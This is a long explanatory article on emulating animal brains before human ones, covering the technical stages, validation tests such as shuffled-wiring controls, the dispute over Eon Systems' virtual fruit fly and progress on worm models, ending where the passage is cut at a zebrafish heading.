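# Emulating animal brains before human ones: assessing the milestones and their risks

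## What brain emulation is and why animals come first

Whole brain emulation would copy a particular nervous system into software in enough detail that the software behaves like the original, and does so through the same internal processes. The work draws on neuroscience, microscopy and computing, and nobody has yet achieved it for any mammal. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) estimates that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on the field's goals. Most of the progress so far has been in three small animals: a roundworm, the larval zebrafish and the fruit fly.

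Science fiction has long called brain emulation "uploading". Researchers still measure their work against *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a roadmap that grew out of a workshop at Oxford in May 2007. Much of the plan rests on the hypothesis that people can emulate a brain without understanding how it produces thought. If they have a complete, accurate inventory of its parts and the right local rules for how each part changes from one moment to the next, the behaviour of the whole should follow. Sandberg and Bostrom accept, however, that researchers need some theory of how neurons work to know which data to collect, and some grasp of behaviour to test the result.

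### Emulation and simulation

Zanichelli and colleagues, following the 2008 roadmap, distinguish simulation from emulation, though many writers use the terms interchangeably. A simulation reproduces a brain's outputs, whether or not it reproduces their internal causes, while an emulation reproduces the outputs by reproducing the brain's internal causal dynamics at a stated level of detail.

Their illustration is a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, trained on one person's diary. Such a model could imitate the writer's style and opinions convincingly. If someone asked it about a childhood memory not in the diary, it would most likely make up a plausible answer. An emulation of the writer's brain would either retrieve the memory or report that there was none. The diary contains far less information than the writer's brain. Many different brains could have produced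 the same pages, so fitting a model to the pages cannot identify the right brain.

Sandberg and Bostrom also define the distinction formally. Let x(t) be the brain's state at time t, I its inputs and O(t) its outputs. A rule f updates the state, so that x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), and a second rule g turns the state into output, so that O(t) = g(x(t)). A computer model has its own state X and its own rules, F and G. The model simulates the brain if, from nearly the same starting state and with the same inputs, it gives the same outputs within some tolerance. It emulates the brain only if F is also the same rule as f when each state of the model is paired with exactly one state of the brain.

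Taken strictly, this definition is too demanding for real nervous systems. Even three connected neurons can behave chaotically, so tiny differences at the start grow until the outputs no longer match. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest a softer standard, in which the model's errors stay smaller than the brain's own noise. The emulation would then do something the original brain might have done, though not necessarily what it did.

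The words "at a stated level of detail" matter because hardly anyone proposes to copy every atom. A programmer who emulates an old computer reproduces its stored bits and logic operations and ignores the electric currents in its circuits. Sandberg and Bostrom assume that brains similarly have a level below which a simple rule can replace the fine detail without changing the behaviour of the whole, a property they call scale separation. They concede that whole brain emulation is infeasible if brains have no such level. In an informal poll at the 2007 workshop, most participants placed the level somewhere between a network of firing neurons and a model that also tracks the chemistry inside small compartments of each cell. Experiments still have to determine where in this wide range the level lies.

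Even specialists do not use these terms consistently. Maximilian Schons, who led the 2025 report, told the Allen Institute, a non-profit research organisation in Seattle, that language models are in a sense brain simulators. In *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026), he says they are not, because their architecture differs from the brain's. Both times he reserved "emulation" for models that copy the brain's architecture, which is the criterion that matters for judging a claimed milestone.

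### Recording, mapping and building

An emulation requires three capabilities: recording a brain's activity, mapping its structure, and building a model that runs in a body.

Recording brain activity requires a living animal. Most neurons signal by firing brief electrical pulses, called spikes. Researchers can insert electrodes, which time each spike to the millisecond but typically reach only hundreds to a few thousand cells. They can also engineer neurons to produce a protein that glows when the cell is active, then film the brain through a microscope. Filming can cover up to a million cells in a mouse, but it is too slow to catch single spikes in many types of neuron. A third technique, optogenetics, lets researchers switch chosen neurons on or off with light and watch how the rest respond, which separates cause from correlation.

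According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the recordings help builders set values in the model, such as how readily a given neuron fires, and then test it. A good model should predict recorded activity that the builders did not use to fit it.

Mapping happens after death and produces a connectome, a map of which neurons in a nervous system connect to which, and through how many synapses (the junctions where one neuron passes a signal to another). Technicians preserve the brain chemically, cut it into slices often only tens of nanometres thick, and photograph every slice with an electron microscope. Software then traces each neuron from slice to slice, but it mistakenly breaks some neurons into several pieces and fuses others together. People have to find and correct these mistakes, and this proofreading has been the slowest part of the work. Schons puts the time needed at 20 to 30 minutes for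 a fly neuron and 40 hours or more for a mouse neuron, which is larger and has many more branches.

Even a perfect connectome leaves out much of the brain's chemistry. Electron microscopes show the shapes of cells but little about chemical details, such as which signalling substance a neuron releases or which receptors lie on the other side of the synapse. These details help determine how strongly one neuron affects the next, so two synapses that look alike in the images may behave differently in the animal.

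Building the model begins with a neuron model, a set of equations that turns a single neuron's incoming signals into outgoing ones. One of the simplest, the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, sums its inputs, loses charge over time and fires when its charge passes a threshold. The more elaborate Hodgkin-Huxley equations model the ion channels, the pores through which electric current crosses the cell's membrane. Every neuron model has adjustable values, and builders who know only the wiring have to guess many of them or infer them from other cells.

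Two further processes make a brain more than a fixed circuit. Plasticity is change in the strength or existence of synapses, and learning and memory depend on it. In neuromodulation, chemical signals such as dopamine or neuropeptides (small protein-like molecules) change how whole groups of neurons behave. In 2008, Sandberg and Bostrom counted more than 200 known neuromodulators and thought an emulation would probably have to include all their interactions, because neuromodulators affect mood, learning and perception. A model can have every neuron and connection and still lack both processes, which is one reason the criteria for a minimal emulation cover more than wiring.

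The last step is embodiment, which connects the brain model to a simulated or robotic body so that it can sense and act. In the virtual version, the brain model sends motor signals to a model body, which moves through a model environment, and sensory signals from that environment return to the brain model. Without this loop, researchers would find it hard to tell whether activity in a model worm amounts to crawling. Sandberg and Bostrom distinguished an adequate body and environment, good enough for the emulation to function and for researchers to evaluate it, from a convincing one that the emulated creature could hardly tell from reality. They expected adequate ones to suffice for early work and did not regard the body as a major bottleneck.

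### The series of animals

The idea of working up through the animal kingdom comes from the same roadmap. Its milestones begin with a very simple organism such as the roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, whose nervous system has a fixed layout. The next is an invertebrate that can learn, such as a snail or an insect, followed by a small mammal (a mouse or rat), a large mammal and finally a human. Sandberg and Bostrom treated the first step as optional, since a more complex invertebrate might be just as good a place to start.

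The current list differs a little. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, the online summary of their report, give these approximate sizes for the five organisms that they follow:

| Organism | Neurons | Brain volume |
|---|---|---|
| Roundworm, adult | 300 | 0.002 mm³ (whole body) |
| Zebrafish, larva of 5 to 7 days | 100,000 | 0.08 mm³ |
| Fruit fly, adult | 140,000 | 0.04 mm³ |
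| Mouse, adult | 70 million | 420–460 mm³ |
| Human, adult | 86 billion | 1–1.5 million mm³ |

The steps between species are very uneven. A zebrafish larva has about 300 times as many neurons as a worm, and a fly has less than 50% more than the larva. A mouse brain has 500 times as many neurons as a fly brain and about 10,000 times the volume, which determines how much tissue a microscope must image. A human brain has roughly 1,200 times as many neurons as a mouse brain.

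The zebrafish larva and the fly are so close that either could come first. The fly has more neurons, but they fit in half the space. The larva is transparent, so a microscope can film most of its brain at once, but by 2025 the fly had a finished connectome and the larva did not. Schons thinks the zebrafish will most likely be the first success among brains of under a million neurons. That would have to be a larva, because an adult zebrafish has about 10 million neurons, according to Zanichelli and colleagues, which puts it much nearer to the mouse.

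Size is only a rough guide to difficulty. The worm has the smallest nervous system on the list, yet the best recordings capture only about half of its neurons, partly because its body bends and twists as it crawls. Schons notes that slicing and tracing work much the same way across species, but researchers often have to reinvent recording techniques for each one.

The list also omits the roadmap's large-mammal step, which was meant to show how well individuality, memory and skills survive the copying, and to let researchers look into safety concerns before anyone tried a human. Zanichelli and colleagues chose organisms that neuroscientists commonly study and name rhesus macaques among the relevant species they could not cover, so they are not advising anyone to skip the step. But anyone who reads their list as a complete sequence will go straight from mouse to human.

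### Why animals come before humans

Animals come first mainly because the scanning would probably destroy the brain. The thinnest nerve fibres are about 50 nanometres across, and no established method can resolve structures that small throughout a living brain. Sandberg and Bostrom report that an X-ray microscope working at that resolution delivers more radiation than a yeast cell can survive. They discuss gentler possibilities, including microscopic devices that would measure the brain from inside, but they build the roadmap around destructive scanning because it is technologically the simplest approach.

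A brain can go through that process only once. If slices tear, or if the finished model turns out to need a chemical measurement that nobody took, researchers cannot go back to the original. A laboratory can replace a fly but not a person, and the earliest attempts are the most likely to fail. Researchers therefore have to prove the method on brains they can replace.

Researchers can scan donated human brains after death without harming anyone, but mapping is only one of the three capabilities. The most useful data combine a connectome with recordings from the same individual while it was alive. Recording from single neurons involves implanting electrodes, altering genes or exposing the brain to a microscope. In humans, researchers can make such recordings only in clinical settings and from very small regions.

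Animals also permit stricter tests. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest training a snail or an insect before scanning it, then checking whether the emulation shows the trained response. A trained response in the emulation would be strong evidence, because it would have to come from the copied brain and not from general knowledge of the species. But the test works only if the emulation copies one individual. Schons expects the first emulations to pool data from many animals, which would produce a generic fly without the memories of any individual fly.

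Another scientific reason to start small is that, in a brain of 100,000 neurons, researchers can hope to record nearly every cell, map every connection and find out which details an emulation can omit. For brains larger than about a cubic millimetre, Schons sees no near-term prospect of complete recordings, so builders will have to infer what neurons do from their structure and chemistry. Zanichelli and colleagues propose to learn the rules for that inference in worms, fish and flies and then apply them to mammals. No one knows whether the rules will carry over. Some of the worm's neurons use graded voltages where a mammal's would use spikes, and Schons calls the whole approach speculative. A validated fly emulation would show that the method can work, but it would be weaker evidence that the method works in a mouse.

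Emulating animals first also carries three risks. First, partial brain emulations, which reproduce only some working part or aspect of a brain, could give AI developers dangerous new capabilities before anyone emulates a human. This is the central argument of *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*. Second, emulated animals might suffer, and Sandberg (2014), in *Ethics of brain emulations*, describes their moral status as uncertain. Third, people could steal emulations or lose control of them, and Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, point out that such systems would be easy to copy.

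## How to check a claim that an animal's brain has been emulated

How close these risks are depends on how far the work has progressed, which announcements alone don't reliably show. A claim to have mapped, simulated or uploaded a brain can refer to any of six stages: scanning the tissue, tracing the neurons through the images, proofreading the tracing, simulating the network, embodying it and validating the result. Checking a milestone starts with finding out which of these stages its makers finished, and for how much of the nervous system.

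### From scan to working model

The basic facts about a scan are how much of the animal it covered, at what resolution, and whether all the images came from one individual. Zanichelli and colleagues report that connectomics researchers usually want three-dimensional pixels 10 to 20 nanometres wide, so that they can make out the synapses. A scan of an insect's brain alone leaves out the neurons that coordinate the legs, which are in the nerve cord, the insect's equivalent of a spinal cord.

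Traced neurons must be proofread before they give a usable wiring diagram. A one-millimetre axon, the long fibre that carries a neuron's output, passes through 50,000 images taken 20 nanometres apart. If the tracing software made an average of one mistake per 50,000 images, only about 37% of such axons would be traced without an error. The share of neurons proofread is therefore a better guide to whether the diagram is usable than the volume scanned. In the largest human sample, about a cubic millimetre of cortex, researchers had identified some 16,000 cells by 2025 but had fully proofread only 104 neurons.

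In a simulated network, it matters which values were measured and which the builders guessed or fitted. For an embodied model, it also matters whether anyone knows which neurons drive which muscles. Where nobody does, builders usually use a stand-in, a hand-written or trained component that does a job the brain model cannot do by itself.

Researchers have neglected validation more often than any other stage of building existing models. The State of Brain Emulation Report's *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) compares 12 landmark simulations on ten dimensions and shows strong modelling of connectivity but limited validation of behaviour.

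### The scales and the minimum

Zanichelli and colleagues grade a model's biological detail on seven scales, which run from pure simulation at the bottom to the fullest emulation at the top:

| Scale | Lowest level | Second level | Third level | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connectivity | Random or artificial | Simple statistical rules | Complex statistical rules, perhaps using part of a connectome | Complete connectome with verified synapses |
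| Share of neurons | Small circuit | One or more whole brain areas | About the whole brain | About the whole body |
| Cell types | One type | Excitatory and inhibitory | Some subclasses | Diverse, possibly including non-neuronal cells |
| Plasticity | None | Limited, such as short-term changes | More extensive, such as rules based on spike timing | Full, including growth and pruning of connections |
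| Neuron model | None specified | Units that do not spike | Point neurons | Neurons divided into compartments |
| Neuromodulation | None | One modulator | Several interacting modulators | Interacting systems with feedback |
| Time resolution | None, or only "before" and "after" | Hundreds of milliseconds or slower | The timescale of spikes | Microseconds or faster |

A "minimal brain emulation" has to reach a certain level on some of these scales. Zanichelli and colleagues say on the project's website that the model must cover approximately all the neurons, follow an accurate synapse-level connectome, include a diversity of cell types, use at least point neurons and run at the timescale of spikes. A point neuron, such as the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, treats the whole cell as one electrical unit. They mention neither plasticity nor neuromodulation, so a model that can never learn or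 become hungry could still qualify.

The report's lead author uses a stricter definition in *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models* (Schons, 2025). He reserves "biologically faithful" for models that also have full growth and pruning of connections, neurons with several compartments, interacting neuromodulators, non-neural cells and a virtual body. In October 2025, he thought no existing brain model was fully accurate by that standard. Experts who agree on all the facts about a model can therefore still disagree about whether to call it an emulation.

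Even the meaning of "whole brain" varies. Zanichelli and colleagues ask for at least 90% of the neurons in their written report, but for 95% of the neurons across 95% of the brain's volume on the website. At least one well-known fly model meets only one of these thresholds.

A model that reaches the minimum is only a candidate. Zanichelli and colleagues call the minimum "necessary, but not sufficient", and they treat faithfulness, or how closely the model's predictions match measurements from the animal, as a separate quantity. They also grade a model on how complex its behaviour is, how much of an individual's personality it captures, whether it copes with situations outside the data used to build it, and whether it can learn over seconds, days or years. High grades for behaviour cannot make up for a low grade on biological detail.

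Nobody knows how much detail is enough, so the scales cannot replace tests. In *Functional Tests Guide Complex "Fidelity" Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, Linssen and Koene (2025) propose using functional tests to guide how much detail to include.

### What each test rules out

The most direct test is to have the model predict recorded activity that its builders did not use to fit it, which exposes a model that has only memorised its data. ZAPBench, a public benchmark that Schons describes, sets this task for more than 70,000 neurons in a larval zebrafish. The first methods tried on it included general time-series models and video prediction, neither of which needs to copy how neurons work, so a good score can come from pure simulation rather than emulation.

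Predicting the effect of switching neurons on or off is harder to fake. Two neurons may fire together because one drives the other or because a third drives both, and recordings often can't distinguish the two. If researchers silence one of the pair in a living animal, a model with the wrong causes is likely to predict the wrong response. The test can also reveal mechanisms missing from a perfect wiring diagram. Zanichelli and colleagues report that the measured flow of signals in the worm often differs from what the anatomy predicts, because some signals travel outside the synapses. A model that passes for a few neurons may still be wrong about the rest, so it matters how many neurons the researchers perturbed and who chose them.

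A similar test applies to the whole animal. Asterisk's *We Can, Must, and Will Simulate Nematode Brains* says a simulated worm should respond to a poke or a light as a real one would, and keep acting like a worm without building up errors over time. This rules out a model that replays a learned routine. In September 2026, a video circulated of a fly connectome playing the video game Beat Saber. According to Mineault's *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026), the system's maker acknowledged that it was overtrained on one track and did not generalise to others. Mineault examined similar demonstrations and found that most of those with available source code did not run a full loop from sensation to movement.

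A model could pass any of these tests for reasons that have little to do with its wiring. To check, researchers need a shuffled control, the same model with its connections rearranged. If the shuffled version performs just as well, the result did not depend on the real wiring, however accurate the map. If it performs worse, some feature of the wiring contributed, and the type of shuffle helps identify which. A shuffle that keeps each neuron's number of connections but changes its partners tests whether the specific partners matter. A completely random network removes much more structure, so its failure is harder to interpret.

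The comparison is fair only if the trained parts of the model get the same training with the shuffled wiring as with the real wiring. A component trained on one network will probably fail on another simply because its inputs have changed.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, makes the logic explicit. Let E be the hypothesis that a model emulates the animal's brain, and B the observation that it behaves like the animal. Observing B multiplies the odds of E by

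P(B | E) / P(B | not E).

A shuffled control helps to estimate the denominator of the likelihood ratio, which is the chance of seeing the behaviour without an emulation. If scrambled models walk as well as the unscrambled one, the ratio is close to 1, and the walking barely changes the odds that the unscrambled model is an emulation.

Builders should also label every stand-in, because a success that comes from a stand-in is no evidence about the brain model. The risk of being misled is greatest with a virtual body that can already balance and walk. As the Carboncopies Foundation argued in *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* (2026), the software in such a body can correct the brain model's mistakes, turning a noisy or badly timed signal into a proper step. The foundation, which works on methods for validating emulations, wants tests of the brain model's internal activity, such as whether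 a digital fly's internal compass behaves like a real fly's and whether the two flies' brain activity matches when they are idle.

### A worm's brain in a fly's body

In *The digital sphinx*, Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026) built a deliberately absurd animal to show that realistic movement proves little. eLife, which publishes papers together with their reviews, released the study in August 2026. The animal's brain is a simulation of the worm's 302 neurons. The number of synapses sets the strength of each connection, and the neurotransmitter determines whether it excites or inhibits. The body is a physics model of a fruit fly, with 42 actuators in its six legs and 148 sensors that measure the angles of the legs and body and how those angles are changing.

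A worm's brain has no natural way to control legs, so the team had to invent one. They fed random mixtures of the fly's sensor readings into the worm's 82 sensory neurons. An artificial neural network then read the activity of the worm's motor neurons and turned it into forces at the fly's joints. The team trained this output network to imitate the joint movements of real walking flies, using deep reinforcement learning, in which a network tries out actions and adjusts itself to earn a higher score. The worm's wiring and the random input connections stayed fixed throughout.

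The chimera walked with joint movements and leg coordination like those of real flies. Brunton and colleagues conclude that a model can reproduce an animal's behaviour without reproducing its biology. They think the worm's connectome only supplied varied activity for the trained network to draw on, and that a randomly connected network would have worked equally well. Computer scientists deliberately use a similar arrangement, called reservoir computing, in which a fixed network feeds a trained output layer.

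A model that certainly does not emulate a fly's brain walked like a fly, so P(B | not E) in the ratio above can be high when a trained component connects the brain to the body.

The editors at eLife rated *The digital sphinx* "valuable" and the evidence for its basic claim "solid". However, the published reviews include the objection that the team never ran the control their own argument calls for. One reviewer asked them to shuffle the connectome, or to replace it with a random network or another simple dynamical system. eLife published the original version without revisions, so the claim that any such network would work remains a plausible conjecture.

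Two reviewers also thought the worm's brain might matter more than the team supposed. Crawling and walking are both rhythmic, so the trained network might have relied on real rhythm-generating circuits in the worm. Brunton and colleagues attribute the rhythm in the model's neurons to feedback from the stepping legs, but only a control could show whether that is correct. One of the two reviewers suspected that the result would be harder to repeat with behaviours such as visual navigation.

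The same reviewer asked how the team could have recognised a meaningless model if they had not built it to be meaningless. If they had used a fly's brain and sensible sensory connections, and the model had walked equally well, the team could not have told from the walking whether the brain was working like a fly's. Another reviewer suggested that a biologically meaningful solution might rely on fewer neurons, but nobody has shown that this sign works.

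### Scoring Eon's fly

Brunton's team had begun the project in December 2025 and hurried to publish it after an announcement by Eon Systems, a San Francisco company. *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly* (Andregg, 2026), by the company's chief executive, presented a virtual fly on 8 March 2026. Its brain combined the graph of connections, connection strengths based on the number of synapses, a map of which neurons excite and which inhibit, and leaky integrate-and-fire neurons. In the company's video, the fly walks towards food, stops to clean dust off itself, and then eats. Both the brain model and the virtual body had already been published.

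Two days later, Eon Systems described the system in *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026). An event in the virtual world, such as sugar touching a leg, activates the matching sensory neurons, and the brain model runs for 15 milliseconds. Software then reads the activity of a few descending neurons, which carry commands from the brain towards the body, and passes simple instructions about speed, turning or grooming to controllers that move the legs. The movement changes what the fly senses, and the cycle repeats.

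The brain model comes fairly close to the minimum:

| Scale | Minimum | Eon's fly | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connectivity | Accurate connectome | Proofread connectome of a fly's brain | Meets it |
| Share of neurons | 90% (report) or 95% (website) | About 127,000 of 139,255 neurons, or 91% | Depends on the threshold |
| Cell types | Diversity of types | Excitatory and inhibitory | Probably falls short |
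| Plasticity | Not required | None | Lowest level |
| Neuron model | Point neurons | Leaky integrate-and-fire | Meets it |
| Neuromodulation | Not required | Largely missing | Lowest level, or close to it |
| Time resolution | Timescale of spikes | Spiking neurons; body and brain exchange signals every 15 milliseconds | Meets it |

The model's neuron count is uncertain because sources report different figures. Schons reports over 127,000 for the published model, and the total of 139,255 comes from Preserving Hope's *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*. Eon Systems says the model has approximately 140,000 neurons, which would pass either threshold. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reports over 125,000, which is almost exactly 90% of the total.

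Cell types are also a matter of judgement. Eon added a separate model of the fly's visual system with 64 cell types, but the company calls that model's activity "decorative" because it hardly affects what the fly does. Without it, the brain model distinguishes only excitatory from inhibitory neurons. The fly clearly fails Schons's stricter definition because it lacks plasticity and uses single-point neurons. Zanichelli and colleagues disclose that Philip Shiu, one of the five people who wrote the scales, is Eon's head of engineering and owns equity in the company.

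The larger problems lie outside the brain model. Andregg acknowledged that Eon could not trace the motor neurons because nobody had scanned the body. In a real fly, about 15,000 neurons in the nerve cord turn the brain's commands into coordinated leg movements, and Preserving Hope points out that Eon simulated none of them. Eon instead used controllers trained to imitate walking flies. It reads only a few of the fly's more than 1,000 descending neurons, and it chose by hand how each one affects the body. Feeding is a partial exception, because the brain model includes a motor neuron for the proboscis, the fly's feeding tube.

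Andregg also claimed "91% behavior accuracy", but neither he nor the company's technical account explained the figure. It is therefore unclear which behaviours it covers and whether anyone compared them with those of real flies. The launch announcement, excerpted in Human Progress' *The First Multi-Behavior Brain Upload*, gives an accuracy of 95% for motor behaviour predictions by the earlier brain model, which had no body. The 91% may also describe that model, but this is a guess. As published, the figure cannot validate the embodied fly.

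### The dispute over the upload claim

Much of the criticism concerns how little the brain model had to do. According to Preserving Hope, a simple script could replace the connectome and produce much the same video by making the fly groom if there is dust, feed if there is sugar, and otherwise walk forward. Realistic movement does not require a connectome. *Artificial intelligence brings a virtual fly to life*, from the research institute Janelia, describes a virtual fly that walks and flies under the control of a network trained to mimic real flies.

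The Carboncopies Foundation adds that Eon's virtual world may be so simple that only one action is sensible at each moment, in which case we can learn little about the fly's brain from its choices. It also notes that the glowing neural activity in the video came from the visual model, while a different model switched the behaviours on and off. A viewer would naturally assume that the glowing neurons were controlling the fly.

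Srinivas Turaga, who leads a group at the Janelia research campus, argued for a control in The Transmitter's *'Digital sphinx' raises questions about connectome models*. He said that any random network connected to the virtual body in this way might produce a walking fly, and that without the details nobody could tell whether Eon's brain model was more accurate than a random network. Eon's technical account reports no shuffled control. Outsiders could not easily run one in March 2026 because, according to The Decoder, the company had published code for the brain model but not for its connection to the body.

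The digital sphinx does not establish how Eon's fly would perform under such a control, because the two systems use training differently. In the sphinx, a trained network turns the activity of the motor neurons into leg movements. In Eon's fly, the controllers can already produce walking, and the brain model selects when to turn, groom or eat. Walking is therefore the wrong thing to test in Eon's fly. A more informative test would compare how well the real wiring and scrambled wiring select actions in an environment where several are plausible.

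Techyes' *No, this is not a fly uploaded to a computer* (2026), a copy of an article from The Verge, reports that other neuroscientists objected to the missing evidence. Alexander Bates of Harvard Medical School wanted a comparison with real flies on clearly defined measures. Shahab Bakhtiari of the University of Montreal wanted enough detail about the software for others to reproduce the work. Aran Nayebi of Carnegie Mellon University said that the model lacked crucial details such as neurotransmitters and the strength of connections. The model does include estimates of both. Software infers the neurotransmitters from images, and synapse counts serve as a proxy for strength, but neither estimate directly measures how strongly one neuron affects another.

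Eon's staff described the result in different ways. When The Verge's reporter asked again, Andregg stood by the claim but conceded that the fly was not a perfect replica and argued that uploading comes in degrees. Shiu told The Transmitter that it was fair to say this was "not a full blown copy of a fly", and suggested "digital twin" or "embodied model" instead. Eon Systems is more cautious still in its technical account, where it compares the descending neurons to a car's steering wheel, accelerator and brake, which let an observer predict the car's path without modelling the engine. The company also warns against treating the fly as proof that structure alone can recover all of a fly's behaviour, and says it is drafting a framework for specifying how faithful an emulation is.

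The car comparison is a reasonable defence of a model meant to predict movement, but an emulation also has to reproduce the engine. Preserving Hope identifies a different weakness in Andregg's point about degrees. If any model built on a connectome counts as a partial upload, the published brain model was already one before Eon gave it a body. "Partial brain emulation" is a fairer description of what Eon showed, but the evidence for it comes from earlier tests of the brain model's feeding and grooming circuits, not from the video.

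## How far the worm and the larval zebrafish have got

Eon's fly had a nearly complete wiring diagram but very little information about how strongly its neurons affect one another. Worm researchers have faced the same problem for forty years. The roundworm *C. elegans* was the first animal with a connectome, but no one has yet emulated it faithfully. Zebrafish researchers worked in the opposite order, filming most of a larva's brain in action long before anyone could trace its wiring.

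### Why the worm's map was not enough

The first worm connectome appeared in 1986. It contains about 5,000 chemical synapses, 2,000 junctions between neurons and muscles, and 600 gap junctions, which are direct electrical links between cells. Zanichelli and colleagues write that mapping it took 15 years because the team had to trace neurons by hand with coloured pens on printed images. It is a composite of five animals: three adult hermaphrodites, a larva and a male. Researchers have since produced about ten more connectomes, each from a single worm.

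Those later maps show that wiring varies more between worms than their fixed set of neurons suggests. As many as 40–50% of the synaptic connections can differ between two hermaphrodites of the same age, although mostly the same pairs of neurons touch each other. Nobody knows yet whether a simulation has to reproduce these differences.

The more serious gap is that wiring maps don't include values such as the strength and speed of each connection. In the worm, electrodes can measure these values in only one or a few cells at a time, and only in a dissected animal that cannot move, so researchers have not measured them in much of the nervous system.

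The worm also relies heavily on chemical signals that travel outside the wiring between neurons. Its genome encodes more than 300 neuropeptides, and biologists have identified 461 pairs of a peptide and a receptor that responds to it. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, no worm simulation had included neuropeptides by 2025.

Recordings could help fill in the missing values, but they are short and incomplete. In one of the larger efforts, researchers filmed about 60 freely moving worms for 16 minutes each. They captured roughly 150 neurons in the head, at 1.7 images of the whole volume per second.

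### OpenWorm and BAAIWorm

OpenWorm, a community project launched in 2011, set out to simulate the whole worm, from its ion channels to the movement of its body. It can model neurons at several levels of detail, from integrate-and-fire units to multi-compartment Hodgkin-Huxley models. Few of the worm's ion channels had been measured, so the builders took many parameter values from related channels in other species.

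The simulated worm can crawl. But in the version that Zanichelli and colleagues describe, signals pass only from the neurons to the body, so nothing the body meets can change what the neurons do. Finding food by smell, seeking a preferred temperature and learning remain goals.

BAAIWorm, which Zhao and colleagues released in 2024, links the worm's neurons, body and surroundings in a closed loop. It reuses OpenWorm's cell shapes and much of its body model, and adds an environment that the worm can sense. Its 136 neurons drive 96 muscles. Each neuron is divided into compartments less than two micrometres long, and the model includes 14 types of ion channel. When placed near an attractive chemical, the model worm approaches it in a zigzag, much as a real worm does.

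The evidence behind this behaviour is uneven. Zhao and colleagues checked their neuron models against electrode recordings for only five neurons, and assigned values to the others by functional group. They then tuned the synapses to reproduce activity recorded in real worms. The correlations between neurons in the model differ from the measured ones by a mean squared error of 0.076. This is a typical error of about 0.28 on a scale from −1 to 1, which is considerable. It measures how well the model fits activity it was tuned to reproduce.

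In separate tests, Zhao and colleagues removed the synapses, the gap junctions and the neurons' branches from their model of the worm. Each change disrupted the network's activity and impaired forward movement. This shows that the model needs connections, but showing that it needs the worm's particular connections would require a control in which they are shuffled.

BAAIWorm is at best a partial brain emulation. Its neuron models are more detailed than the minimal emulation requires, but it includes only about 45% of the worm's neurons, far short of the 90% threshold. Its synapses stay fixed after tuning, so it cannot learn, whereas a living worm can learn to associate a smell with food. Because its data come from many animals, it does not copy any individual.

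### Stimulating the worm's neurons one by one

If the wiring determined how signals spread, a good model built from the connectome should predict what happens when one neuron becomes active. Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*. In worms engineered for both optogenetics and imaging, they activated a different neuron every 30 seconds and filmed the others, for up to 40 minutes per worm. Across 113 worms, they covered 23,433 pairs of neurons, two-thirds of all possible pairs in the head.

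In 1,310 of those pairs, or 6%, the second neuron responded consistently enough to pass a strict statistical test. The true number of functional connections is probably higher. But many pairs joined by a synapse reliably showed no response, and some neurons responded strongly to cells they were not directly connected to.

Randi and colleagues also built a model from the connectome, using synapse counts to set the strength of each connection and gene expression to estimate whether it was excitatory or inhibitory. Its predictions had an R² below zero, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average response. When they fitted the strengths and signs to the measurements, without adding new connections, agreement improved but remained poor.

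Part of the explanation is chemical signalling outside the synapses. The team repeated the experiment in 18 mutant worms that cannot properly release neuropeptides and some other chemicals used for this signalling, and the anatomy predicted their responses somewhat better. Fifty-three pairs of neurons were functionally connected in normal worms but not in the mutants, so these pairs may rely entirely on this "wireless" signalling. Some of it took effect in less than a second, so people building an emulation cannot dismiss neuropeptides as a slow background influence.

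The experiment also has limits. The worms were immobilised, and the engineered strain moved at less than a fifth of the normal speed even when free. The responses varied between trials and between worms, sometimes even in sign, so the atlas is an average over animals too.

A later analysis of the same data makes the connectome look more useful. *Bridging the gap between the connectome and whole-brain activity in C. elegans* describes a model in which neurons can influence one another directly only where the connectome links them. According to The Transmitter's *Worms help untangle brain structure/function mystery* (2025), Matthew Creamer, Andrew Leifer and their colleagues fitted the model to part of the stimulation data and used it to predict the rest. It captured responses even between neurons that share no synapse, through indirect routes in the network. When Creamer scrambled the connections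 or removed the constraint, the model performed poorly.

This is the shuffled control that Eon did not report, and the worm's real wiring passed it. The 2023 study also tried fitting the connection strengths, but under simpler assumptions, so the improvement seems to come from a better model of how activity unfolds over time. Leifer thinks most signalling travels along the wires. Creamer cautions that wireless signals may still matter a lot for particular connections, and that differences between animals may have hidden some of them.

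Other modellers can also check their models against the atlas. *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* (2025) repeats the experiment in software, stimulating a core set of simulated neurons one at a time and comparing the responses with the measured ones.

### A proposal to measure the whole worm

In *Whole-brain, bottom-up neuroscience*, Boyden and Körding (2025) argue that existing data sets on the worm are too small for a whole-worm model and hard to combine because they come from different animals. They propose running several kinds of experiment on the same worm and repeating this for many worms.

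While the worm is alive, researchers would stimulate neurons, singly and in groups, and record how all the others respond. They would then preserve the worm and enlarge its tissue with expansion microscopy, which uses a swelling gel to pull the tissue apart evenly until a light microscope can resolve the synapses. This method can also show where particular proteins are. Researchers could then combine the wiring, molecules and responses from the same animals to try to learn how a neuron's molecules determine its behaviour.

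Success would mean correctly predicting the results of experiments that nobody had yet done. Boyden and Körding suggest deleting an ion channel in the model, then deleting the matching gene in a real worm and comparing the two. They also suggest stimulating the same neuron in both.

A worm with 300 neurons has 44,850 pairs of neurons that could be stimulated together. At one stimulus every 30 seconds, trying each pair once would take about 370 hours, and trying every group of three would take about 37,000 hours, so researchers would have to choose a small, informative sample. Zanichelli and colleagues report that a similar proposal from 2023 assumed thousands of hours of experiments but gave no public budget. They add that the worm's tough outer layer often blocks the chemicals that expansion microscopy depends on. When their report came out in September 2025, no organisation had been set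 up to do the work.

### What zebrafish recordings cover

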